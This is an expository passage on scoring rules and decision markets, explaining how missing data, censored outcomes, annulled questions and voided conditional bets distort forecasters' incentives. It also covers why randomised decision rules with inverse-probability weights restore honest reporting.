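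Correcting the reports afterwards is less reliable. The association could in principle reverse the formula to turn 0.5625 back into 0.3, but it would have to know how much each forecaster had adjusted. When r0 is zero and everyone reports 1, it cannot recover the forecasters' original probabilities from their reports.

### Missing data, censoring and selective labels

Statisticians usually discuss unseen answers in terms that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Let Y be the answer and X the facts on record about a case. Answers are *missing at random* if

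Pr(missing | Y, X) = Pr(missing | X).

Answers are missing at random if, once we know X, the answer itself has no further effect on whether it is missing. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* illustrates this with a calculus course in which students who do badly on a test at the start are more likely to drop out before the final one. If dropping out depends only on the first score, the missing final scores are missing at random. As Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, the name is misleading because the missing scores may still be lower on average than the others. If missingness is also unrelated to X, the data are missing *completely* at random.

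For a scoring rule, it also matters who knows X. In the fruit-crate example, only the inspector who couldn't see the port had a reason to misreport, giving 0.25 instead of 0.175, because the importer opened 20% of the crates from the bad port and 5% of those from the good one. The importer can correct this without knowing r1 or r0 by giving opened crates from the bad port a weight of 5 and those from the good port a weight of 20. The inspector's best report is then 0.175 again. Weighting wouldn't help the roofer's association if customers reply *because* their roofs leak, and the association can't tell from the replies whether this is happening, because it would need the missing answers.

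In medical studies, a patient's survival time is *censored* if the researchers stop following him before he dies. Suppose a doctor must forecast whether a patient will die within five years. She believes he has a 20% chance of dying in the first two years, a 20% chance of dying in the next three, and a 60% chance of surviving. The researchers follow half the patients for five years and the rest for two, depending on when they joined. They learn of all the early deaths but only half of the later deaths and half of the survivors. That makes r1 = 0.75 and r0 = 0.5, so the doctor's best report is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

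*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael et al., 2026) derives a version of the Brier score that corrects for this. It multiplies the score for each death by the chance that a patient still in the study at that point would have stayed until year five. Here early deaths get a weight of one half, while later deaths and five-year survivors count fully. Scored deaths then have a total weight of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and scored survivals have 0.3, so the best report is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

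The correction assumes that, given the recorded facts about a patient, when he leaves the study is independent of when he dies. This assumption fails if patients drop out because they feel worse. The weights also have to be calculated from something other than the forecast being scored. In experiments by Jonkers and colleagues, scores whose weights came from that forecast sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

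Their logarithmic version suggests another way to handle the bridge. The forecaster gives a probability for each year, and if the bridge is still open at the start of 2027, she scores the logarithm of the probability she gave that it would last that long. Because an open bridge now counts as evidence, the organiser can pay her in 2027 without encouraging her to report 1. However, this rewards honesty only about the years before 2027, because her probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2029 affect that payment only through their total.

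The *selective labels* problem arises when somebody's decision determines which answers we see. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their co-authors described it in 2017, mainly using the example of bail hearings. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date. Suppose 100 defendants look the same on paper, but the judge can see that 60 of them have family in the courtroom. Those 60 would miss court 10% of the time, and the other 40 would miss it half the time. If she releases only the 60, the recorded rate is 10%, although the rate for all 100 would be 26%. A forecaster scored on these records does best by reporting 0.1. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on such records predicts what happens to people a human has already judged suitable for release.

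Differences in leniency between judges can help estimate how many detained defendants would have missed court. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the 2017 work used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. If a lenient judge would release 90 of the 100 defendants, including 30 of those without family present, about 21 of the 90 would miss court. The rate for all 100 must then be between 21% and 31%, depending on how many of the last ten would miss court. Another approach assumes that defendants whom judges consistently detain would have missed court. But this assumes the judges were right, which is a problem if the aim is to find out whether they were.

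In some settings only yes answers ever come in. Machine-learning researchers call this positive and unlabeled learning, and *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of patients who may or may not visit a doctor about a disease. Weighting by 1/r0 is impossible because r0 is 0, but an organiser who knows r1 can instead score every case on whether a yes comes in. Suppose 40% of people with the disease get a diagnosis, and nobody without it does. A forecaster who thinks someone has a 30% chance of having the disease should expect a 12% chance of a diagnosis. If the organiser multiplies each report by 0.4 before scoring it against the diagnoses, the forecaster's best report is 30%.

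### Annulled questions

Forecasting sites sometimes cancel a question instead of answering it. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if the facts are clear but the question rested on a mistaken assumption or its terms didn't cover what happened. Forecasters get no score in either case.

Cancelling a question doesn't distort forecasts if, given what forecasters know, cancellation is equally likely whether the answer would have been yes or no. Suppose a question depends on a government statistic, and the agency stops publishing it to save money. Forecasters lose some of their reward for research, but they have no reason to misstate their probabilities. They do have a reason if the agency stops publishing because the number was embarrassing, since cancellation then depends on the answer.

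A more likely example is an election in which a forecaster gives the incumbent a 40% chance of winning. If he wins, there is a 5% chance that the site cancels the question. If he loses, he may dispute the count, which raises the chance of cancellation to 50%. Her best report is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.30), or about 0.56, so she reports him as the favorite even though she thinks he will probably lose. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ambiguity is far more common in controversial cases, where people most need a trustworthy forecast.

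In the discussion of the post, one commenter thought it was fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute. How much this changes a forecaster's best report depends on the question. If she thinks yes and no are equally likely, and the disputed 5% would all have resolved yes, her best report falls only from 0.5 to 0.474. If the event has a 5% chance and always leads to a dispute when it happens, her best report falls from 0.05 to zero.

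Metaculus also warns against questions that can realistically end only as yes or annulled. A question might ask, for instance, whether a company knew about a defect, when there is no way to establish that it didn't. Then r0 is zero, and everyone should report 1. The site could instead ask whether a court will find by a given date that the company knew, and resolve the question as no if none has. That question always resolves, but forecasters would be estimating the probability of a finding, which may be much lower than the probability that the company knew.

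Forecasters who are losing have the most reason to ask for a question to be cancelled. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion of markets on the prediction site Manifold, one commenter took a trader's demand for cancellation as a strong sign that the market should stand. If a site tends to grant such requests, it will mostly cancel questions with surprising answers. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.9 can then safely report 0.99, since the site will probably cancel the question if the event doesn't happen.

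## How voided bets reward misleading forecasts in decision markets

In the fruit importer example, an inspector paid -(p - y)^2 will underrate a bad crate if a low rating is likely to keep it shut. If the importer opens only the crates he rates above 0.5, she never looks inside the ones he thinks are probably bad.

To avoid negative scores, the importer might add a point to each, giving the inspector 1 - (p - y)^2 for every crate she opens. He now expects 0.76 from an honest report of 0.6, so he stops hiding bad crates. But if he honestly reports 0.4, she leaves the crate shut and he earns nothing. If he reports 0.51 instead, she opens it and he expects 1 - 0.24 - 0.0121, or about 0.75, so she wastes time on crates that he thinks are probably fine.

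Adding a constant is harmless when she opens every crate or picks them by lot, because every report gains the same amount. Here the chance of resolution depends on the report, so we can write it as r(p), and the expected payment is

r(p) [q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0)].

Adding c to the score adds c r(p) to this, which is c for reports above 0.5 and zero for the rest. The importer is in effect paying the inspector an extra c for each report that gets a crate opened.

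With a threshold of one half, a constant of exactly 0.25 avoids both problems. An inspector who believes 0.6 then expects to gain 0.01 by reporting honestly, and one who believes 0.4 expects to lose about 0.002 by reporting 0.51. But every report up to 0.5 earns zero, so he has no reason to distinguish a 40% risk from a 4% risk. The right constant also depends on the threshold, and no constant works for thresholds below one half. In a decision market, the threshold for choosing one action is the forecast for its best rival, which a trader can also move.

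### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of a decision market in April 1996. In *Policy Markets*, he asked how voters could learn whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely. People would bet on war in two markets. The organiser would call off the bets in one market if Clinton lost, and in the other if he won. The two prices would estimate the chance of war under each result.

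Traders can get the same effect by buying and selling four tickets, each worth $1 in only one case: Clinton and war, Clinton and no war, war without Clinton, and neither. If the "Clinton and war" ticket costs 6 cents and the two Clinton tickets together cost 60 cents, traders put the chance of war at 10% if Clinton wins.

In *Decision Markets*, the slides for an October 1999 talk, Hanson (1999) paired other choices with measurable results, such as who runs a company with its stock price, or school vouchers with test scores. He later named the use of such markets in government "futarchy". Organisations have only begun to try decision markets in the last few years, according to *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

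In the version theorists usually study, the organiser runs one conditional market for each action. When trading ends, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. The organiser pays out on that market and voids the rest, because nobody will find out how the other actions would have turned out.

The organiser can run each market with a *market scoring rule*, which Hanson also invented. The market opens with a starting forecast, and traders change it one at a time. When the question resolves, each trader receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Suppose a market opens at 0.5, Ann moves it to 0.7, Ben moves it to 0.9, and the answer is yes. Under the quadratic rule, Ann receives -0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 and Ben receives -0.01 + 0.09 = 0.08. The organiser pays 0.24 in total, which is the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. She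 would never pay more than 0.25 in this market, however many people traded.

A trader can't change the score of the forecast before hers, so in an ordinary prediction market her best single forecast is her honest belief. If the market stands at p0 and she believes q, she expects to gain (p0 - q)^2 by moving it to q. She might still do better overall by misleading other traders now and correcting them later. Theorists often exclude this possibility by assuming that traders are *myopic*, meaning that each considers only the payment for her current forecast.

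Voiding changes even a myopic trader's incentives. She gains (p0 - q)^2 if the market she corrected pays out, and nothing if the organiser voids it. She therefore wants the decision maker to choose the action whose forecast she has corrected most, even if that action is bad.

### Solar or wind

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will follow the final forecasts.

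If she is honest, she lowers the solar forecast to 1/3 and leaves the wind forecast at 2/5. The company then invests in wind, and the organiser voids the solar market. She has saved the company from a mistake but earns nothing, because she didn't change the wind forecast.

Suppose she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company invests in solar, and her correction from 2/3 to 1/3 now counts. She expects to gain (2/3 - 1/3)^2 = 1/9. (Chen and colleagues get 2/9 because their quadratic rule doubles the scores.) She loses nothing on her false forecast for wind, because the organiser voids that market.

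| Final move | Solar | Wind | Company invests in | Company's chance of profit | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about both | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 2/5 | 0 |
| Calls wind hopeless | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Corrects solar only partway | 0.41 | 2/5 | Solar | 1/3 | 0.105 |

The last row shows a subtler way to mislead, which leaves no wild claim about wind in her record. She can earn almost as much by lowering the solar forecast to 0.41, just enough to improve it without changing the decision.

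A trader with good news faces the same temptation. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If he reports honestly, the manager will hire B, and he will gain nothing from his information about A. If he instead reports 70% for A and pretends that B's chance is lower than that, the manager will hire A. He then expects to gain 0.01 under the quadratic rule, and his false report about B is never scored because B isn't hired. He could also get A hired by exaggerating A's chance to 81%, but he would lose about 0.002 on average because that report would be scored.

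In these examples, nobody trades after the false forecast. If another trader restores wind to 2/5, the company chooses wind and the organiser scores the false forecast after all. A trader who had lowered wind to zero would then lose 0.16 on average. But she only needs to get wind below 1/3, and if she lowered it to 0.3 she would lose 0.01 on average. An honest report earns nothing, so she does better on average with this smaller lie unless the chance of a correction is above about 92%.

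A market for a single action can have the same fault. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Dynomight discusses a plan for a blogger to let readers bet on whether he will reinstate banned commenters after reading their appeals. Suppose he reads only appeals whose final price is above 25% and cancels the other bets. If an appeal is priced at 30% and a trader believes the probability is 20%, moving the price to 20% voids her own bet. Under a market scoring rule, she would do better to stop at 26%, which keeps the bet valid and gains her 0.0064 on average. Dynomight concludes that people who think such prices are too high will tend to stay out, which pushes the prices up.

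### The impossibility result

The same problem arises under every strictly proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the trader in the energy market still earns nothing by reporting honestly and expects to gain 0.23 by calling wind hopeless. Under any such rule, a trader expects to gain by correcting a wrong forecast but earns nothing by leaving a right one alone. So whenever she agrees with the market's forecast for the best action but disagrees with its forecast for another, she can gain by making the best action look worse.

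In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action the unique best policy for traders in a decision market, even if the traders are myopic. Chen and colleagues later extended this result to every decision rule without full support, meaning any rule that can give some action zero probability.

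The result applies only to markets in which several people forecast in turn and each is paid for improving on the last forecast. Othman and Sandholm also showed that a decision maker who consults a single expert can pay him so that he honestly identifies the best action, though he may not give honest probabilities for all the actions.

### What a conditional price measures

Even if every trader is honest, the prices in a decision market can make the wrong action look best. A price conditional on an action reflects both the action's effect and everything traders would learn from the fact that somebody chose it.

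Suppose 200 towns are each deciding whether to build a flood wall, and traders bet on whether each town will flood. Half the towns have a high risk and half a low one. A wall halves a town's risk. Each council has a private report from an engineer that reveals its town's risk, but the traders can't tell the towns apart. Councils build a wall in 90 of the 100 high-risk towns and 10 of the 100 low-risk ones.

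| Chance of a flood | With a wall | Without a wall |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk town | 20% | 40% |
| Low-risk town | 5% | 10% |
| Average over all 200 towns | 12.5% | 25% |
| Honest price, given the council's choice | 18.5% | 13% |

Ninety of the 100 towns with walls are high-risk, so about 18.5 of the 100 flood. Ten of the 100 towns without walls are high-risk, so about 13 of the 100 flood. A mayor who took the prices as advice would conclude that walls make floods more likely. Yet the traders have made no mistake, and anyone who priced the wall bets at 12.5% would lose money.

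Statisticians write the 18.5% as P(flood | wall), the chance of a flood given that we see a wall. They write the 12.5% as P(flood | do(wall)), the chance of a flood if somebody builds a wall without regard to the risk. A proper scoring rule can reward an honest estimate of the first number, but the mayor needs the second.

Anders_H's 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave an early example in which the choice between two presidential candidates has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. The risk is nevertheless 1/3 given that one wins and 1/4 given that the other does, so a voter who relied on conditional prices would firmly prefer one candidate for no reason.

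Dynomight found a possible real case in 2022, on a site where people bet points instead of money. The prices implied an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Part of that gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes fighting. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

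Commentators already treat such prices as advice. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimated that the Democratic candidate Graham Platner was lowering his party's chance of winning an election by about ten percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate came from how the price of a Democratic win moved with the price of Platner dropping out. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news behind these price moves mainly changed his chance of dropping out and didn't otherwise affect the party's prospects. Direct bets on the result if he dropped out would avoid that inference, but their price would understate the benefit of replacing him if he dropped out because of a scandal that also hurt his replacement.

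### Hanson's replies

Hanson warned about a "more-informed decider" in his 1999 slides. In one slide's example, a company's board knows more than the traders about how the company would do with and without its chief executive. Based on what the traders know, the board should dismiss him. But the price for keeping him reflects only the cases in which the board would keep him, which are those in which its extra information makes him look good. The prices can therefore favor keeping him.

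Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* argues that the problem is rare, because Hanson designed that example as a worst case and most of the other cases he plotted show less distortion. He says conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision maker uses information that the prices don't contain. He therefore suggests letting people with inside information trade, or publishing what they know. If each council released its engineer's report, the prices for a high-risk town would be 20% with a wall and 40% without, which is the right comparison.

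He also suggests letting prices determine the decision, so that no official's private knowledge can affect it. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), objects that prices can contain information that an individual trader lacks. Suppose a bent coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, and the two are equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. If the seller will first scan the coin and refund the buyer unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the bet stands only if the coin is the 60% one. Dynomight argues that other traders' bids work like a less accurate scan, so if those bids determine whether the coin is flipped, each trader should pay more than 40 cents.

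This can even rank the actions in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and void the other market. If traders expect to learn which way B lands before the close, a contract on B is nearly riskless. If B always lands heads, the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser voids its market and buyers get their money back.

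Bolton Bailey tried this on the prediction site Manifold, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts. Bailey revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Until then, traders bid B far above A, although they knew A was more likely to land heads. The prices were right by the close, so the final decision was sound.

Dynomight then described a version in which the prices can be wrong at the close too. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about B, so either event is equally likely to come first. Contracts on B stand if the market closes first (50%), or if traders first learn that B always lands heads (29.5%). They stand 79.5% of the time and pay out 59% of the time, so each is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, the slightly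 worse coin.

The loss is one percentage point here, but it can be much larger. By the same arithmetic, a trick coin with a 45% chance of always landing heads would trade at about 62 cents. If the market closed early, the organiser would flip the trick coin instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blames information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides, so he proposes deciding right after the price is set. If nobody knows the best moment to decide, the organiser can open a new market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. No news could then arrive between the price and the flip, so coin B would trade at 59 cents and coin A at 60. If the truth about B was sure to come out soon, waiting would be worth about 84 cents, because the organiser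 could flip B if it always landed heads and A if it didn't.

A commenter on Dynomight's post made a related defense, arguing that bidding too much for an unlikely action is safe only while somebody else's later bids will decide whether it happens. A trader who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads can safely bid 45 cents if the organiser needs a price of 50 to flip it. If her own bid takes the price past 50 and nobody learns anything more, she has bought a bad bet. The prices of unlikely actions may therefore be wrong even though the market picks the right action. The argument seems correct when no news can arrive after the last bid, but it doesn't cover the version with a random close, where the organiser will flip the overpriced coin.

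Hanson's remedy probably works against late news, but it makes the problem of voided bets worse. If everyone knows when the market will close, the last trader knows that her forecasts will determine the action, just as the trader in the energy market did. A random closing time would make it harder to be sure of trading last, but would also bring back the conditions under which traders overpriced the trick coin.

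Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix the problem if the organiser refunds every bet whose final price is below some threshold. Suppose Carla and Dan agree that the price has a 50% chance of ending above the threshold, and that the coin would then have a 60% chance of landing heads. If the price ends below the threshold, Carla thinks the chance of heads would be 30% and Dan thinks 10%. Overall, she believes the chance of heads is 45% and he believes it is 35%. They disagree only about cases in which they would get their money back, so any given bid has the same expected return for both. No formula can therefore make 45 cents the only best bid for her and 35 cents the only best bid for him.

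### Settling bets only on random decisions

Dynomight's preferred solution is to roll a 20-sided die after trading closes. If it lands on 1 through 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can choose any action, including the one the prices favor. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she flips a coin to choose the action.

In the flood-wall example, traders would now be betting only on towns where a coin flip decided whether to build a wall. Having a wall is therefore unrelated to the risk a town faced beforehand, so traders betting honestly would set prices of 12.5% with a wall and 25% without. The councils can keep their engineers' reports secret and still use the prices 95% of the time.

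This also removes the reward for lying about wind. Each energy market now pays out with probability 1/40, whatever the final forecasts are. The honest trader expects to gain 1/360 by correcting the solar forecast. If she called wind hopeless, she would lose 0.004 on average without making the solar market more likely to pay out.

Since these amounts are small, the organiser may need to raise the stakes. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, participants considered settling bets only 0.1% of the time and making them 1,000 times as large. Traders would need a lot of money to back such bets. One participant suggested running 1,000 markets on different questions and settling the bets in only one, chosen at random. A trader could then use the same money to back her bets in all 1,000, because she could lose it in only one.

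The remaining drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes act at random, which could leave a high-risk town without a wall. This matters less where a random choice does little harm. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for 100 expensive medical or social trials and letting people bet on the result of each. A funder would pay for five trials chosen at random, settle the bets on those, refund the others, and use the prices to choose ten more trials.

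Nobody would choose a president at random, but the winner of an almost tied election depends largely on luck, so Hanson has suggested markets that pay out only if the vote is that close. Dynomight points out that a narrow result can have effects of its own. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a narrow loss, the market would make electing his opponent look more dangerous than it would be if she won clearly.

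Dropping a good plan at random usually does less harm than carrying out a bad one. Overcoming Bias therefore proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the markets would otherwise approve. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random, and the flood-wall example suggests that they would. If chance blocks 5 of the 100 walls that councils want, 105 towns have no wall, and about 14.1% of them flood. The price without a wall rises only to that level from 13%, so walls still look harmful.

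If the no-wall bets counted only in towns where chance had blocked a wall, their price would be 37%, compared with 18.5% for the wall bets. Those prices give the correct effect of a wall in towns whose councils want one. Traders would still have no reason to work out what a wall would do in towns whose councils don't want one, because none of their bets would depend on it.

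## Why every action needs some chance of being taken

For honesty to be every trader's only best policy in a decision market, whatever the other traders do, the decision rule must have full support, meaning that every action always has a nonzero probability. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2011. They also showed that full support is enough if the organiser pays more for forecasts about unlikely actions. Both results assume, as before, that traders are risk-neutral and myopic.

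The proof needs only two traders who disagree about one action. Suppose the company choosing between solar and wind energy is certain to reject wind under some final forecasts. Both traders think solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, but one gives wind a 2/5 chance and the other gives it 4/5.

Let d_s and d_w be the probabilities that the company picks solar and wind. A trader who believes the chances of a profit are q_s and q_w expects any given report to earn her

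d_s [q_s A + (1 - q_s) B] + d_w [q_w C + (1 - q_w) D].

A and B are the payments for that report if the company picks solar and makes a profit or a loss, and C and D are the same for wind. When d_w is zero, the wind terms, including q_w, disappear. The two traders agree about q_s, so they expect the same payment from any given report. But one trader would honestly report 2/5 for q_w and the other 4/5, so honest reporting can't be the single best choice for both.

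The organiser can set A and B however she likes. For example, she could fine traders for extreme forecasts about wind, but the fine would push both traders toward the same report.

### Paying more for unlikely actions

If the rule has full support, the organiser can score the forecasts for the action the company takes and multiply each trader's gain by one over that action's probability. The trader's expected payment is then

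d_s × (1/d_s) × (her expected gain on solar) + d_w × (1/d_w) × (her expected gain on wind),

and the probabilities cancel. She expects to earn what she would in two ordinary prediction markets that both resolve. Under a strictly proper rule, honesty about both actions is therefore her only best policy. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that works for a random sample of crates, except that here the forecasts can change the probabilities.

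In the earlier example, the market's estimated chance of a profit was 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agreed about wind but thought solar's chance was only 1/3, and she gained by making wind look worse. Suppose the company now takes the better-looking action 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

| Final move | Chance the company picks solar | Expected gain without weights | Expected gain with weights |
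|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (solar 1/3, wind 2/5) | 10% | 0.011 | 0.111 |
| Puts wind just below solar (0.33) | 90% | 0.0995 | 0.106 |
| Calls wind hopeless (0) | 90% | 0.084 | -0.049 |

Without weights, choosing at random hardly helps. By reporting 0.33 for wind, the trader makes her correction to solar nine times as likely to be scored, and she risks only a small loss on wind. She would prefer to report honestly only if the company took the better-looking action barely more than half the time, but then the company would hardly be using the market.

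With weights, her correction to solar raises her expected score by 0.111 whichever action looks better. The false forecast for wind lowers her expected score by (0.4 - 0.33)^2, or 0.0049, and brings no offsetting gain.

Weights don't work without the random choice either. If the company always takes the better-looking action, that action has a weight of 1. The other action has a probability of zero, so it has no defined weight, and the trader's bets on it are again voided.

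The expected payment doesn't contain d_s or d_w, so traders don't need to know them. Chen and colleagues point out that the company can wait to fix its rule until trading has closed and it has seen the forecasts. It can then choose 90%, 99% or any other probability below 100%. Traders only have to trust that every action will have some chance and that the weights will match the real probabilities. If the company announced a 10% chance for solar but really gave it 1%, the honest trader's correction would be worth 0.011 instead of 0.111.

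Weighting can also correct the misleading prices in the flood-wall example, where walls looked harmful because councils built them mostly in high-risk towns. Suppose each council had drawn lots, with a 90% chance of a wall if its engineer reported a high risk and a 10% chance if he reported a low one. A wall in a high-risk town would get a weight of 1/0.9 and a wall in a low-risk town a weight of 10. The 90 or so walls in high-risk towns would then have the same total weight as the 10 or so in low-risk towns. The honest price would be 12.5% with a wall, the average of 20% and 5%, and 25% without one, and both are correct. But the councils would have to draw real lots, because if nine in ten high-risk councils chose to build, their reasons might be related to the danger of a flood.

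Some results about prediction markets also hold for a weighted decision market, because it pays the same on average as a set of separate prediction markets. Suppose each piece of information a trader has bears on solar or on wind, but not both. If the traders are myopic and take turns, the final forecasts will reflect everything they know. If they plan ahead, they may mislead one another for a while, but the forecasts will still reflect everything they know in the long run. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when the same information bears on both actions, as news about electricity prices would.

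### The general form, and an exception for one expert

Multiplying an ordinary score by 1/d isn't the only payment that works. With two actions, the convex curve behind every strictly proper scoring rule becomes a bowl-shaped surface G over a square, where each point in the square is a pair of forecasts, p_s for solar and p_w for wind. Let G_s and G_w be the slopes of the bowl in the two directions at the trader's report, and let y be 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss. The score for that report is

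G + (y - p_s) G_s / d_s if the company picks solar, and
G + (y - p_w) G_w / d_w if it picks wind.

The trader receives this score minus the same score for the forecasts she replaced. On average, her report scores

G + (q_s - p_s) G_s + (q_w - p_w) G_w,

which is the height, at the point for her beliefs, of a flat plane that touches the bowl at her report. Since the plane lies below the bowl everywhere else, she does best to report the point for her beliefs. Chen and colleagues proved that every strictly proper decision market has this form, apart from side bets that average zero. The 1/d is therefore unavoidable.

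A decision maker who consults a single expert has slightly more freedom than one who runs a market. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 scores -0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. She can assign that score without learning the answer, so she can rule out wind whenever the expert reports exactly 0.5. If he reports 0.49, his score depends on the answer, so she has to give wind some chance of being chosen. This doesn't work in a market, because even if the final forecast for wind is 0.5, an earlier trader may have reported a different number, and she can't score that forecast without trying wind.

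Reports of exactly 0.5 for wind form a line across the square. Chen and colleagues proved that if the payment makes honesty the expert's only best policy, the reports that leave an action untried are "nowhere dense". These reports can form lines or scattered points, but every patch of the square contains a smaller patch with none of them.

To see why, suppose such reports filled a small patch. The patch would then contain two beliefs that differ only about the untried action. An expert with the first belief could report the second and expect the same score as an honest expert who holds the second. Since honesty must be strictly better for the first expert, he must expect a higher score from honesty than the second expert does. The same argument works in reverse, so each would have to expect a higher score than the other, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception will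 have much practical use.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the single-expert result from a more general theorem that also covers auctions. The derivation assumes only that the expected payment for a fixed report is a straight-line function of the expert's beliefs. When a report gives an action no chance of being taken, the bowl must be flat in that action's direction, as it is at 0.5 under the quadratic rule.

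### What random choice costs

A company can make the chance of taking the worse-looking action as small as it likes, but the payments grow as that chance shrinks. The table covers the honest trader in the energy market, assuming she is right about both actions. The last row also assumes both markets opened at 0.5.

| Chance of taking the worse-looking action | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chance of a profit | 39.3% | 39.9% | 39.99% |
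| Trader's gain or loss if the company picks solar | 3.33 | 33.3 | 333 |
| Standard deviation of her payment | 1.05 | 3.33 | 10.5 |
| Organiser's largest possible loss | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |

Her average gain is 0.111 in every column. Going from 10% to 1% raises the company's chance of a profit by 0.6 percentage points and multiplies the largest payments by ten. The next step raises that chance by less than 0.1 percentage points and multiplies the largest payments by ten again.

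The 0.25 limit on an organiser's loss in an ordinary prediction market doesn't carry over to decision markets. Chen and colleagues show that her possible loss in a strictly proper decision market has no limit if the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the company chose each action with a probability proportional to its forecast. If traders put solar near 1 and wind at 0.001, the company would pick wind about one time in 1,000, and the organiser would then owe about 250 if wind made a loss. The amount she could owe grows without limit as the forecast for wind approaches zero.

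She can instead start from her budget, using a method Chen and colleagues call approx-max. For each action, she takes the most she could owe before weighting, given the opening and final forecasts, and divides it by the budget. The result is the lowest probability she can give that action without risking going over budget. She gives every action its minimum and adds the remaining probability to the action that looks best. The average payment to traders is the same under every rule that gives each action some chance, so if she cares only about averages, she can't do better within the budget.

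Suppose both energy markets opened at 0.5 and closed at 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. Before weighting, the organiser could owe at most 0.139 on solar and 0.09 on wind. With a budget of 5, the minimum probabilities are 2.8% for solar and 1.8% for wind, so she picks wind 97.2% of the time. With a budget of 1, she has to pick solar 13.9% of the time. If her budget is below about 0.23, the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no decision rule can keep her within budget.

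The method awkwardly requires the organiser to try an action that looks hopeless more often than one that looks mediocre. If traders had lowered solar's forecast to 1%, she could owe 0.25 on it before weighting, and with a budget of 5 she would have to pick it 5% of the time. The formula also sets a minimum probability of zero for any action whose forecast ends where it began. She has to give that action a small chance to keep full support, but this doesn't raise the most she could owe.

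The harm from choosing at random depends on the actions. Picking solar 10% of the time does little harm, because solar is almost as good as wind. But if one option would probably bankrupt the company, even a 1% chance of picking it may be too high. The total chance of a bad choice also grows with the number of options. With 20 proposals and a minimum of 1% each, the company passes over the best-looking one 19% of the time.

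*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes another mechanism because of these drawbacks, scoring forecasts against a substitute for the outcome.

### Whether the decision maker will keep her word

The manager choosing between two developers would sometimes have to hire the slower one, which Chen and colleagues concede is "simply not credible behavior". The chance that she will do so encourages honest forecasts only while people are trading. Once trading ends, she gains nothing from hiring the slower developer except a reputation for keeping her word. If traders expect her to ignore a random draw that picks the slower developer, they have the same reasons to lie as before.

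She could let somebody else make the draw in public. In a 2006 article that Overcoming Bias quotes, Hanson imagined an official who commits to rolling two dice and, if both come up 1, flipping a coin to decide whether to change a policy. If bets count only when the coin is flipped, bets on each option pay out with probability 1/72 and need a weight of 72. With Chen and colleagues' weights, the organiser could also score bets on the other 35 of the 36 possible rolls. The official's preferred option would then have probability 71/72 and a weight of about 1.01, while the other would still need a weight of 72.

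Nobody can commit someone else to choosing at random. In the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, one participant wanted a market on whether Apple would win if it sued him, but he couldn't make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

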